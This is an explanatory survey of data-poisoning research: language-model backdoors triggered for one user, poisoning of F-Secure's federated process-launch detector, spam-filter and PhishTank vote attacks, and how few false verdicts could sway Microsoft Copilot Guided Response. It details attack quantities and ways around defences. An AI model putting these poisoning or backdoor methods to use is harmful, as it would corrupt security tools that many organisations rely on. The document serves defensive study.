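Some kinds of clean data make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without patches, that rate rose to 60.5%.

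In the original training data, every digit from 0 to 4 had a patch and the label 7, so the network could predict the label from the digit's shape and largely ignore the patch. With the added images, shape alone no longer predicted the label, so the network relied on the patch and also labeled other patched digits as 7.

The effect can be even larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy still answered Michael in English. But when they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned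 and disappeared when all or none were.

The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a test with outdated bird names, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones answered as if it were the nineteenth century 77.3% of the time. A model trained on 100 poisoned examples, with the same total, did so 7.7% of the time.

How clean data affects a backdoor therefore depends on what the data contains. Correct examples with the trigger train the model against the backdoor, as when honest federated clients had correctly labelled pictures of the aeroplanes the attacker had chosen. Similar examples without the trigger can teach the model to rely on the trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor but did not remove it completely.

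| Source | Bad contributions | Clean data | What happened as clean data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating example above | 20 fake ratings | From 20 to 5,000 honest ratings of the same item | The shift fell from 1 point to 0.008 |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | From 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of general text | The backdoor worked about equally well |
| Wei and colleagues | The same number of copies | From 100 billion to 500 billion tokens of general text | Models memorised the copies less well |
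| Clarke and colleagues | 500 mislabelled digits | Up to 9,000 similar digits without the patch | The error rate rose from 9.8% to 60.5% |

### Where the overall share still governs

Almost every honest contribution counteracts an untargeted attack, so the local share of bad contributions is the same as the overall share. This is why the theoretical limits for federated learning are stated as fractions of all clients.

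Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured untargeted damage in language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and compared each model's predictions on clean text with those of an unpoisoned model. The relative increase in error was close to Cε^a, where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do because they were measuring overall quality.

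The exponent a determines how much an operator gains by filtering out some of the poison. In a well-behaved model, a small poisoned share ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The error is flat near its minimum, so it rises only with ε², and removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples. In one version of their simplified model, removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the damage about 32-fold if there are far more examples than parameters, but less than fivefold if the two numbers are comparable.

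Many attacks target more than a single rare input but less than the whole model. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues targeted one subgroup of the inputs, an approach they consider especially relevant to large, diverse datasets. The attack causes errors on ordinary inputs, without a trigger. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the data and the attack needs one false example for every two honest ones in that subgroup, the attacker has to add only 0.5% to the whole dataset. At the same ratio, a subgroup ten times as common would require ten times as many false examples.

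The overall share of bad contributions is also a reasonable guide when contributors judge nearly everything in the system. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) found that tampering with a recommender model's parameters tended to do less damage when the data was denser, meaning that users had rated a larger fraction of the items. This is in line with earlier results on fake profiles.

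Medians and majority votes work well on such well-covered targets. If 5,000 honest users have rated an item, 20 fake top ratings move the median by only ten places in the sorted list, which usually leaves it unchanged. But if only 20 honest users have rated it, 21 fake top ratings are enough to make the median the top rating. Similarly, if four fifths of honest voters reject a false claim, an attacker needs 3,001 fake votes to get a majority to accept it when there are 5,000 honest voters, but only four when there are five.

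## What happened when researchers poisoned shared security detectors?

In a 2020 experiment with 247 clients, one dishonest client sent a single false report that made a suspicious event look much less suspicious to all the others. The data came from real computers, but the researchers carried out the attack themselves. Most newer studies of shared intrusion detectors use public benchmark data and measure whether overall accuracy falls, so they are weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could hide one intrusion.

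### A detector that counts program launches

F-Secure, a Finnish security company whose corporate business is now called WithSecure, ran the experiment as part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, describe a detector that records which programs start which others. A running program is called a process, and one process often launches another, as when a browser opens a PDF reader. In past attacks, the most reliable warning sign was a common process launching another common process that it hardly ever launches. For example, Microsoft Word starts many processes, and many processes start the Windows command prompt, but Word very rarely starts the command prompt. When it does, the likely cause is a malicious document from a phishing email.

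Rare processes alone are a poor warning sign, because installers and updates launch them all the time. The detector therefore compares how often process A launches process B with how often it would do so by chance:

score(A, B) = P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Here P(A, B) is the share of all launches in which A starts B, P(A) is the share in which A starts anything, and P(B) is the share in which anything starts B. The logarithm of this ratio is called the pointwise mutual information. Suppose the clients report a million launches, with Word as the parent in 10,000 and the command prompt as the child in 20,000. If the two were unrelated, Word would start the command prompt about 200 times, for a score of 1. If Word started it only once, the score would be 0.005.

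Each client counts its own launches in a table with one row per pair of processes. A server adds up the tables and sends the total back to every client. The detector then ranks all launches by score and sorts them into anomaly categories, each covering a tenth as many launches as the one before. The last column below shows the cut-offs applied to the 22,478,835 launches in the experiment.

| Category | Position, counting from the lowest score | Approximate rank in the experiment |
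|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | Above the lowest 10% | After 2,248,000 |
| 10 | 1% to 10% | 225,000 to 2,248,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% to 1% | 22,500 to 225,000 |
| 30 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,250 to 22,500 |
| 40 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 225 to 2,250 |
| 50 | 0.0001% to 0.001% | 22 to 225 |

The categories go up to 90. This detector treats whatever is common among its clients as normal. Unlike Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, it does not learn from analysts' verdicts.

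### Three attacks from one client

The 247 clients each recorded launches for 24 hours. They reported 91,007 launches on average, but one client reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total. The attacker controlled one of the clients (0.4%) and could change anything in its table before sending it. In federated learning, this is called model poisoning. The attacker had seen the previous global table, which every client receives, but did not know what the honest clients would report next.

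In the first attack, the client exaggerates how often the chosen launch occurs. In the Word example, about 205 false launches would raise the score from 0.005 to 1. They would be only 0.02% of all launches, but that is enough because the attacker has to outweigh only the honest reports about that pair. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on a random selection of rare pairs. When they added exactly the number of launches calculated from the previous table, the attack succeeded only about half the time, because the honest reports had changed since then. When they added 20% more, it always succeeded.

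The attacker needed a few hundred or a few thousand false launches if one of the two processes was not very common. For the database program postgres.exe launching conhost.exe, the attacker needed 13,683 to reach category 20 and 145,920 to reach category 1.

The second attack lowers the counts of the parent and child processes instead, which also raises the score. The attacker cannot stop honest clients from reporting launches, so it has to put negative numbers in its own table. This worked in 70% of cases when the goal was category 1 and in 80% when it was category 20. Sometimes the attack overshot, making the score negative and putting the pair in category 90. The attack is also trivial to block, because no honest client can report fewer than zero launches.

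The third attack moves the cut-offs and leaves the chosen pair unchanged. The client falsely reports many launches of other pairs with even lower scores, which fill the places below the chosen launch and push it up the ranking. Too many launches of any one false pair would raise its score above the chosen pair's, so the attacker spreads them over many pairs.

| Chosen launch | False pairs | False launches | Share of all launches | Category before and after |
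|---|---|---|---|---|
| fshoster32.exe starts chrome.exe | 616 | 9,047 | 0.04% | 50 to 30 |
| OfficeClickToRun.exe starts rundll32.exe | 3,258 | 345,466 | 1.5% | 40 to 10 |

The category boundaries explain these results. A launch in category 50 is among the day's 225 or so most suspicious. When 9,047 false launches rank as more suspicious, it falls to category 30, which begins at about rank 2,250. The attacker would have needed about 22,500 false launches to push it to category 20.

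Whether a move from 50 to 30 would hide an intrusion depends on where the operator sets the alarm. Category 30 is still the most suspicious 0.1% of launches, but in this system that is over 22,000 a day, far too many for analysts to investigate. The third attack can also make other intrusions harder to notice, because other rare launches that score higher than the false ones move up the ranking too.

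### Why the false report did not stand out

Looking for a table unlike the others failed to identify the dishonest client because the honest tables were already so different from one another. A developer's machine may launch thousands of short-lived processes while compiling a program, and a receptionist's may launch a few dozen all day. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the scores of four clients and found four completely different distributions. Rejecting tables that are far from the global total fails for the same reason.

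The volume of false launches wasn't conclusive either. The 9,047 in the smaller attack were about a tenth of what an average client reports. The 345,466 in the larger one were almost four times the average, but adding them to the busiest client would have increased its total by only 6%. The larger attack changed the cut-offs enough that an operator who monitored them would probably notice, while the changes from the smaller one looked like ordinary day-to-day drift.

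Comparing a client with its own past worked better. Kirichenko and colleagues took a client that normally reported 93,423 launches and added the false ones to its table. Large additions were obvious, but additions of a few hundred were still hard to detect. The method also needs a record from when the client was honest, so it would not help against one that was dishonest from its first day.

### Does it help to give every client equal weight?

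Kirichenko and colleagues recommended normalising the tables by converting each client's counts into shares that add up to 1, so that every client has the same weight. The busiest client's influence would fall from 25% to 0.4%, and no single client could supply the 1% of launches that the third attack needs to reach category 10.

Normalising also gives more influence to clients that record fewer launches. If a client with 10,000 genuine launches added the 9,047 false ones, the false launches would make up almost half of its table and 0.19% of the normalised total, which is nearly five times their share of a simple sum.

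Later that month, a follow-up report from the same project withdrew the advice. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested the first attack on a larger group of 3,149 clients. They chose five rare pairs, each reported by one to five honest clients, and tried to move them to category 1. They compared the simple sum with normalising and with two of the robust rules from federated learning, the median and the trimmed mean. Most clients never launch a given pair, so the researchers applied these rules only to the clients that had reported it, and trimmed only the highest counts. The follow-up numbers the categories from 1 to 10, so its category 6 corresponds to the first study's 50. The table shows how many of the five pairs ended up in category 1, 2 or 3.

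| Rule | 1 dishonest client (0.03%) | 5 dishonest clients (0.16%) | 10 dishonest clients (0.32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Normalising, with 10% trimmed | 5 | 5 | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 5 | 5 | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean, 30% | 2 | 5 | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean, 50% | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Marchal and colleagues concluded that normalising can make poisoning easier to do and harder to notice, because it shrinks the large honest tables that would otherwise dilute the false one. The evidence for this is mixed. Compared with the simple sum, normalising lowered the final count for three of the five chosen pairs and raised it for the other two.

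The trimmed mean fails because few clients report each pair. If two honest clients and one dishonest client report a pair, 30% of three clients is less than one, so the rule discards nothing. Five dishonest clients outnumber the honest ones for most of these pairs, even though they are only 0.16% of all clients. The one pair that the median and the 50% trim still protected had five honest reporters, and a sixth dishonest client would have defeated the 50% trim. Most pairs in the data came from fewer than ten of the 3,149 clients, and the launches an attacker wants to hide are rare by definition.

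None of the rules fully stopped the third attack. With the simple sum, one dishonest client moved most of the pairs from category 6 to category 4. The robust rules kept some of them in category 5, but many of the false pairs came from that client alone, so there were no honest counts to compare them with.

The robust rules also changed the detector when nobody was attacking it. They moved pairs by about one category on average compared with the simple sum, which F-Secure had tuned and tested. The median and the 50% trim moved some pairs by as many as five categories, which could take a highly suspicious launch from category 6 to category 1, as an attacker would want.

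### A filter for false reports

Marchal and colleagues had more success with a filter that rejects suspicious tables before the server adds them up. For each category from 2 to 10, the filter calculates the share of a client's launches that fall in that category and the share that come from the category's most frequent pair. These 18 numbers vary less between honest clients than the raw tables do, because they depend only on how much of a client's activity is unusual, not on which programs it runs. The filter learns their normal range from honest tables and rejects any table outside it.

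In the tests with one dishonest client, it caught all 1,000 false tables for each of the five pairs, under both the first and third attacks. When 50 clients split the first attack, each reporting a fiftieth of the false launches, it missed at most one of them. AUROR, an older method that sorts clients into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect, missed more than half of the false tables for some pairs when 50 clients took part. It also rejected over 500 honest tables.

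These results depend on how strict the filter is. Against the first attack, Marchal and colleagues used a setting that rejected 6.1% of honest tables. If one client among 3,149 were dishonest, that setting would reject about 190 honest clients to catch it. A more lenient setting rejected only 0.1% of honest tables, and in a preliminary test it still caught 4,477 of 4,500 false ones. The researchers also chose the 18 numbers with these attacks in mind. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to stay within its limits.

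The lenient version then ran for three months in F-Secure's experimental system, which received over 40,000 tables a day. It rejected 20 to 80 of them a day, with no known attack under way. Marchal and colleagues investigated 20 clients it had repeatedly rejected. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four used rare software that launches many processes, and six had recently installed software or were installing or repairing it. Two were undergoing authorised security tests, and on another the user was apparently analysing malware. Those last three were not trying to poison the detector, but their tables would have trained it to treat malicious launches as normal.

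### Federated intrusion detectors on benchmark data

Researchers more often study poisoned intrusion detectors by dividing a public dataset of network traffic among simulated clients. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, did this with ten clients and plain federated averaging. The task was to classify traffic as benign or malicious. One client poisoned between 1% and 25% of its data, which is 0.1% to 2.5% of all the training data. Here are the results on one of the two datasets, known as CIC, when that client flipped labels:

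| Share of the client's labels flipped | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shared model | 96.8% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 77.4% | 3.2% | 92.0% |

These swings are probably due mostly to unstable training, since poison is unlikely to ruin a model at 1%, do nothing at 3% and ruin it again at 10%. The accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave every example the same label and that label changed from run to run. The models had probably learned very little even without an attack. The clients' average training loss was then 0.64 on this dataset and 0.68 on the other, close to the 0.69 of a model that considers both answers equally likely.

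Nowroozi and colleagues concluded that label flipping fails because the server would easily notice it, and that "feature poisoning" is more dangerous. In that attack, the client changes the values of the most informative measurement but not the labels. With 1% of the client's data poisoned, accuracy stayed at 96.4% and the reported success rate was 96.3%. That success rate is hard to interpret. For label flipping, the researchers calculated it as the model's accuracy on test data with every label reversed, which equals 100% minus the ordinary accuracy. If they also used accuracy on altered test data for feature poisoning, a high success rate would mean that the model still classified the altered examples correctly.

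Two other studies examined label flipping. In one of them, *WeiDetect* (2025), 15% of the clients flipped labels. The proposed defence scores each client's model on validation data and excludes models that score unusually poorly. When the malicious clients poisoned only a small part of their data, the defence worked about as well as Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME on a dataset of darknet traffic. When they poisoned half their data, it did about 12% to 16% better than the others on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

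Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, gave one of three clients false labels for 60% of its data. That client's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared model's accuracy remained stable without any defence. The shared model was a collection of decision trees from all three clients rather than an average of their parameters. If each client supplies a third of the trees and the trees vote, the two unpoisoned clients can outvote the poisoned one on anything they both recognise. However, the clients had seen different types of attack, so the shared model could still have made errors on a type that only one of them had seen, even though its overall accuracy was stable.

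One client in three did no visible damage here, but one in 247 was enough to do damage at F-Secure. The main difference is that Muallem and colleagues' client spread its false labels over everything it had seen, whereas F-Secure's client used all its false reports to change the rating of a single launch.

### Spam that trains the filter

Research on poisoning security tools that learn from people's reports goes back further. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) ran the spam-filter attack that NIST describes against SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They imagined an organisation that trains one filter on all its users' mail. The attacker can send emails but cannot label them, and everyone correctly labels the attacker's emails as spam.

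If the training data contains equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, a word's basic score is the share of emails containing it that are spam. Suppose the filter has 5,000 of each, and "invoice" appears in 50 legitimate emails and five spam ones. Its score is 5/55, or 0.09. After the attacker sends 101 spam emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.68. The attacker doesn't need to know which words matter, because each email can contain a whole dictionary.

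With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and Nelson and colleagues considered it useless. They acknowledged that the attacker's emails made up a much larger share of the words than of the messages. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

An attacker can also block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In this "focused" attack, the attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 ordinary ones, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of it 60% of the time.

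Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new email and rejects the email if including it causes too many errors on known mail. In a small test, the defence caught every dictionary attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because the focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet and may not visibly affect how the filter classifies past mail. An operator who tests each tenant's verdicts against old alerts would face the same problem.

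### Who decides a vote on phishing sites

PhishTank is a public service where volunteers report suspected phishing websites and vote on whether the reports are right. Other security tools then use the results. In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton (2008) analysed its records from February to September 2007. In that time, 3,798 users took part and cast 881,511 votes, an average of 232 each. However, 25 moderators, or 0.7% of the users, cast 74% of the votes.

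Limits on the share of dishonest participants assume that each has about the same influence. If a few participants cast most of the votes, corrupting one very active user could do more damage than adding hundreds of occasional ones. Moore and Clayton doubted that phishing gangs were organised enough to bribe moderators. They worried more that attackers could register many accounts and use them to protect their own sites or to discredit PhishTank by making it block legitimate sites.

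The usual remedies work badly when participation is this uneven:

- A limit on votes per user would silence the most helpful volunteers, and an attacker could get around it with more accounts.
- Excluding everyone with more than 5% invalid reports would remove 44% of the people who submit reports. The single most active submitter also had the most invalid reports, 578.
- Requiring a record of correct votes is easy to satisfy, because 97% of the reports were genuine. An attacker could vote "phishing" every time and build up an excellent record.

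Attackers could even earn that record without harming other criminals much. One gang's sites accounted for 60% of all reports, because the gang gave each victim a different address for the same site and PhishTank held a separate vote on each address. A new account could vote on many of these duplicates without adding any new information. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter avoids this weakness in principle, since it rewards raters only for improving a prediction, which another correct vote on an obvious case doesn't do.

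Honest voters also made the same mistakes as each other. Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed, 39 of which had labelled legitimate sites, including eBay's, as phishing. Twelve of the 42 had been unanimous. Users whose votes were mostly on disputed reports voted on the same reports almost 90 times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton thought it likelier that these users shared the same misunderstandings than that they were colluding, but a system that looks for coordinated voting might not be able to distinguish the two.

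### Real data and real attackers

None of these studies attacked a working service. They differ in how much of the rest was real.

| Study | Where the data came from | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 247 real clients over one day | Simulated |
| Marchal and colleagues | 3,149 real clients, then over 40,000 tables a day for three months | Simulated in the first part, none known in the second |
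| Nowroozi and colleagues; *WeiDetect*; Muallem and colleagues | Public datasets divided among simulated clients | Simulated |
| Nelson and colleagues | A public collection of emails, with real filter software | Simulated |
| Moore and Clayton | Real votes on a live service | None, only an analysis of weaknesses |

The F-Secure data show how few real clients share any given rare event, which a benchmark dataset divided among clients may miss. Even with these data, the researchers chose the targets and knew how the detector worked. F-Secure's own summary of the work, *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), describes practical attacks on real machine-learning systems as close to non-existent, as far as the company knew. The campaigns against Gmail and VirusTotal that NIST describes are exceptions.

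## How well do these threat models fit a multi-tenant security service?

These threat models fit a multi-tenant security service only loosely. Its customers pay to take part and can submit only verdicts on their own alerts, so the service as a whole would probably be harder to ruin than most federated systems in the experiments. But some detections are so rare that one customer can supply most of the verdicts on them, and for those the published percentages of malicious contributors are almost no help in estimating the risk.

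### The assumptions side by side

The last column of this table treats a published share as an estimate of the share of tenants that an attacker would need.

| | Federated learning | Shilling | Pooled security service | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | Thousands to billions of devices, or up to 100 organisations | About 900 to 22,000 users in the main datasets | Thousands of tenants | Uninformative, since the same share means a different number of attackers |
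| Cost of an identity | About $25 for a phone, almost nothing for an emulated one | Usually a free account | A subscription, or one stolen analyst login | Uninformative, since cost limits what attackers can afford, not what they need |
| What a contributor can submit | Any update, or only data | Ratings of any item | Verdicts on its own alerts | Too low if it comes from model poisoning |
| Knowledge of the model | Complete for model poisoning, none for data poisoning | From one average to everyone's ratings | Its own alerts and recommendations | Too low if the attack requires inside knowledge |
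| Contribution size | Equal, or in proportion to data | At most one rating per item | Very uneven | Too high if the attacker's tenant records many verdicts |
| Heterogeneity | From slight to strong | Strong, but many users share tastes | Strong, since tools and definitions differ | Too high if it comes from clients with similar data |
| Whether anyone can check the truth | The server cannot see the data | Ratings are opinions | Experts can investigate an alert, at a cost | Too low if experts review the affected verdicts |
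| Attacker's goal | Lower accuracy, or a chosen error | Promote or demote an item | Get one kind of intrusion dismissed | Too high if it comes from untargeted attacks |

Because tenants can submit only verdicts, an attacker would need to control many of them to ruin the service as a whole. Relabelling a class of examples did only modest damage even when 10% of federated clients did it, and in a service with 6,000 tenants, 10% would be 600 companies.

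An attacker who wants only one intrusion technique dismissed has to outweigh only the honest verdicts on that technique, so they don't need 600 companies. Demoting an obscure film is similar, because the attacker has to outweigh only that film's few honest ratings.

Tenants know little about the model, but they can see its output. In the federated systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the model being trained is separate from the one in use on the device, so an attacker who queries the device's model learns nothing about an attack in progress. A tenant of a security service, however, receives recommendations on its own alerts and can see whether those recommendations change.

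Figures on how unevenly customers record verdicts are rare. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports some for an AI agent that searches for attacks other detectors missed, which Microsoft has deployed to tens of thousands of customers. Over 120 days, in a sample of 12 regions, 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts. The ten most active supplied 23% of the grades, or about 25 each, while the other 198 averaged about four. That is far less concentrated than the voting on PhishTank, but it combines the grades for all kinds of attack. If the 1,088 grades were spread evenly over 500 kinds, each would have about two, and one organisation could easily supply both.

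Nobody can prove a film rating wrong, but experts can in principle establish whether an alert was a real attack. Customers' verdicts are less dependable. In their 2024 work on Copilot Guided Response, Freitas and Gharib found that 81% of the triage model's errors in one region involved benign positives. They blame the lack of a standard definition of "benign positive", which leads to inconsistent verdicts between and within organisations. An odd verdict may therefore come from an honest tenant that uses the term differently.

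### How Copilot Guided Response learns from verdicts

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response recommends a verdict for each new incident, which is a group of related alerts. It also recommends ways to contain an attack and finds similar past incidents. As Freitas and Gharib describe it, Microsoft trains the model for verdicts, called the triage model, in these steps:

1. Once a week, separately in each geographic region, the system collects past alerts and the verdicts that customers' analysts gave them. Depending on the region, the data go back between 7 and 180 days.
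2. It describes each alert by its organisation, detection rule, product, category and severity, along with 67 numerical measurements. Organisations and rules with fewer than ten alerts share a generic label.
3. It combines the alerts into incidents and drops those without a verdict. If an incident has several verdicts, the majority wins, and a tie counts as a true positive.
4. It treats incidents with the same combination of detection rules as one type. For each type and verdict, it keeps at most 1,000 incidents, chosen at random.
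5. It uses principal component analysis to compress tens of thousands of columns into about 40 numbers per incident.
6. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on 70% of the incidents. It uses 10% to choose the settings and 20% to test the result.
7. It compares the new model's overall score with the previous model's, and expects the two to be within a few percentage points.

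Freitas and Gharib also released GUIDE, a public dataset of about a million incidents with customers' verdicts. It covers two weeks and 6,100 organisations in one region, and random identifiers replace sensitive details. The triage model for the same region had only about 46,000 graded incidents for training and testing. The cap in step 4 and limited computer memory probably explain much of the gap between the two figures. The region had 31,000 detection rules, so many of them must have had only a handful of graded incidents, or none.

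### What limits one tenant's reach

Training a separate model for each region confines a tenant's influence to its own region. The search for similar past incidents covers only the tenant's own organisation, so false verdicts there could mislead only that tenant's analysts.

Including the organisation as an input lets the triage model learn that tenants differ. If one company calls every alert from a certain rule a false positive while fifty others call them true positives, a decision tree can split on the organisation and apply that company's verdict only to its own alerts. But if only one tenant has graded a rule's alerts, the training data contains no evidence that this tenant is unusual, and the model may apply its verdicts to everyone.

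The compression in step 5 complicates this. A column that marks one small tenant or one rare rule is almost always zero, so a 40-number summary may keep very little of it. The model might then treat a rare rule's alerts much like other alerts from the same product. Honest verdicts on those other alerts would weaken an attack on the rare rule, but the model would also be less able to distinguish the tenant that submitted the false verdicts from other tenants.

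The cap of 1,000 protects against flooding. If a tenant filed 50,000 false-positive verdicts on one type of incident, at most 1,000 would remain. However, the cap applies to each kind of verdict separately, which can help a dishonest minority. Suppose honest tenants have recorded 5,000 true positives for a common incident type, and an attacker adds 500 false-positive verdicts. The cap cuts the true positives to 1,000 but keeps all 500 of the attacker's verdicts, so the attacker's share rises from 9% to 33%. The cap has no effect on a rare type with a few dozen verdicts. Freitas and Gharib introduced the cap to save memory, and they describe no limit on how many verdicts one organisation can contribute.

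The service also withholds low-confidence recommendations. Microsoft sets the threshold so that about 90% of the recommendations should be correct, and at that level the triage models cover 41% of incidents. Conflicting verdicts on a rule would tend to lower the model's confidence, so a weak attack might suppress a correct recommendation without producing a false one.

### What the overall score would miss

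The next table shows how the triage model classified the test incidents in the region that GUIDE comes from.

| Customer's verdict | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

Freitas and Gharib say the model rarely mistakes a true positive for something else, and give a figure of 2.4%. That is 220 mistakes out of all 9,160 incidents, but only 1,149 of those incidents were true positives, so the model got 19% of them wrong. These results include uncertain recommendations that the service later removes, so its customers should see fewer such mistakes.

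Microsoft compares models by their macro-F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and averages the three results. For this table it is 0.910. If an attack made the model dismiss ten more of the real intrusions as false positives, the score would fall to 0.908. Even 90 such errors would lower it by only about two points, and Microsoft tolerates a drop of a few points from one week's model to the next because customers keep adding new products and detection rules that make the score fluctuate.

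This calculation assumes that the test incidents have correct verdicts, but they are a random fifth of the same customers' graded incidents, so about a fifth of an attacker's false verdicts would end up in the test data. A model that had learned the false verdicts would be marked correct for reproducing them, and its score might not fall. GUIDE has a similar limitation because its training and test sets contain the same mix of organisations and rules. A model scores well by learning each organisation's habits, whether or not the verdicts are right.

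Microsoft also evaluates Copilot in Defender, the wider product, with measures such as groundedness, coherence and fluency. These measures assess the quality of generated text and would not show that the recommended verdict on one rare alert had changed.

Freitas and Gharib report no poisoning test, so the effect of false verdicts on the actual model is unknown. Outsiders could use GUIDE to test a similar model, because it identifies the organisation and detection rule for each alert. A researcher could reverse one organisation's verdicts on one rule, retrain the model and count how many of its predictions for other organisations' alerts changed.

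### What has changed since 2024

Copilot Guided Response is still in use. In their 2026 paper, Freitas and Gharib say their new agent leaves triage to other Security Copilot systems, citing the Guided Response work. Microsoft's current documentation still lists triage recommendations and still describes similar incidents as limited to the customer's own organisation. Neither source explains how Microsoft now trains the triage model, so the weekly schedule and the cap may have changed.

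The biggest documented change is a second source of recommendations. *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response* (AmitZeevi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that the service now also uses TITAN, a system that shares information about attackers' infrastructure between customers. If an incident involves an internet address or email sender that TITAN classifies as malicious, the analyst receives advice on triage and containment.

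Customers' verdicts influence TITAN too. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how TITAN gives each address, file or sender a reputation score between 0 (benign) and 1 (malicious), then spreads these scores to connected items. The initial scores depend partly on how many organisations call the item a true positive and how many of its alerts have that verdict. A tenant that files 100 false verdicts adds only one to the first count but could add 100 to the second. Microsoft does not disclose each factor's weight, so outsiders cannot tell which matters more.

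TITAN's links also expire quickly. In the published settings, links between alerts and internet addresses last at most 12 hours, and links between alerts and files last a week. An attacker would have to keep supplying false verdicts to TITAN, whereas false verdicts could stay in the triage model's training data for months.

A newer system that ranks incidents by urgency avoids learning from verdicts. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe how it gives more weight to features that are rare among all tenants in a region. If the last 30 days contain N incidents, and n of them have a certain feature, its rarity is

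log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could distort this weighting by flooding the shared data with a feature to make it look common. Because the weight is logarithmic, the attacker would need to add many incidents. In a hypothetical region with a million incidents, 99 of them with the feature, adding 900 more with the feature would reduce its weight by a quarter, and adding 9,900 would halve it. Microsoft monitors changes in how often features occur and can return to an earlier version of the model. This monitoring should detect a sudden flood of 9,900 incidents, but a slow increase might look like normal change.

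Other recent features keep a customer's influence within its own organisation. Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* explains how administrators can upload guidelines that shape the recommendations their own analysts receive. Microsoft also offers a triage agent that analysts can correct in plain language. When an analyst corrects its verdict on a reported email, the agent learns from the correction only if the analyst chooses to teach it. The software then checks for conflicts with earlier lessons, and an administrator can reject the lesson later. The documentation describes these lessons as the organisation's own context. If Microsoft does not pool them, a false lesson would harm only the tenant that entered it.

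A setting also lets customers choose whether Microsoft may use their Copilot data to build and validate its security AI model. It is unclear whether this setting covers the verdicts that train Guided Response. If it does, there could be far fewer contributors than customers, and each contributor would have more influence.

### One tenant among 6,000

A hypothetical service shows how far apart the possible percentages can be. It has 6,000 tenants and 600,000 verdicts in its training data. One detection fires on an obscure remote-access tool, and only five tenants have ever investigated it. They recorded ten verdicts, all true positives. A sixth tenant then records 90 false-positive verdicts, which brings the detection's total to 100.

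| Measure | Calculation | The sixth tenant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1 / 6,000 | 0.017% |
| All verdicts | 90 / 600,000 | 0.015% |
| Tenants with verdicts on this detection | 1 / 6 | 16.7% |
| Verdicts on this detection | 90 / 100 | 90% |

The first figure is well below the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a realistic ceiling for data poisoning. It is also much smaller than the one client in 247 that was enough to change a launch's rating in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment.

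Suppose the service recommends a verdict whenever at least 90% of past verdicts on a detection agree. Before the attack, it recommends "true positive" to anyone who sees this alert. After one false verdict, 10 of 11 verdicts still agree, so the recommendation stays. After two, only 83% agree and the recommendation disappears. The attacker needs 90 false verdicts to make the service recommend "false positive" to the other 5,999 tenants. For a common detection with 20,000 honest verdicts that all agree, the attacker would need 2,223 false verdicts to remove the recommendation and 180,000 to reverse it.

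A real model would also learn from similar detections, so its output would change less abruptly. Hillel and colleagues' experiments on chatbot feedback suggest that verdicts on unrelated detections would not help much.

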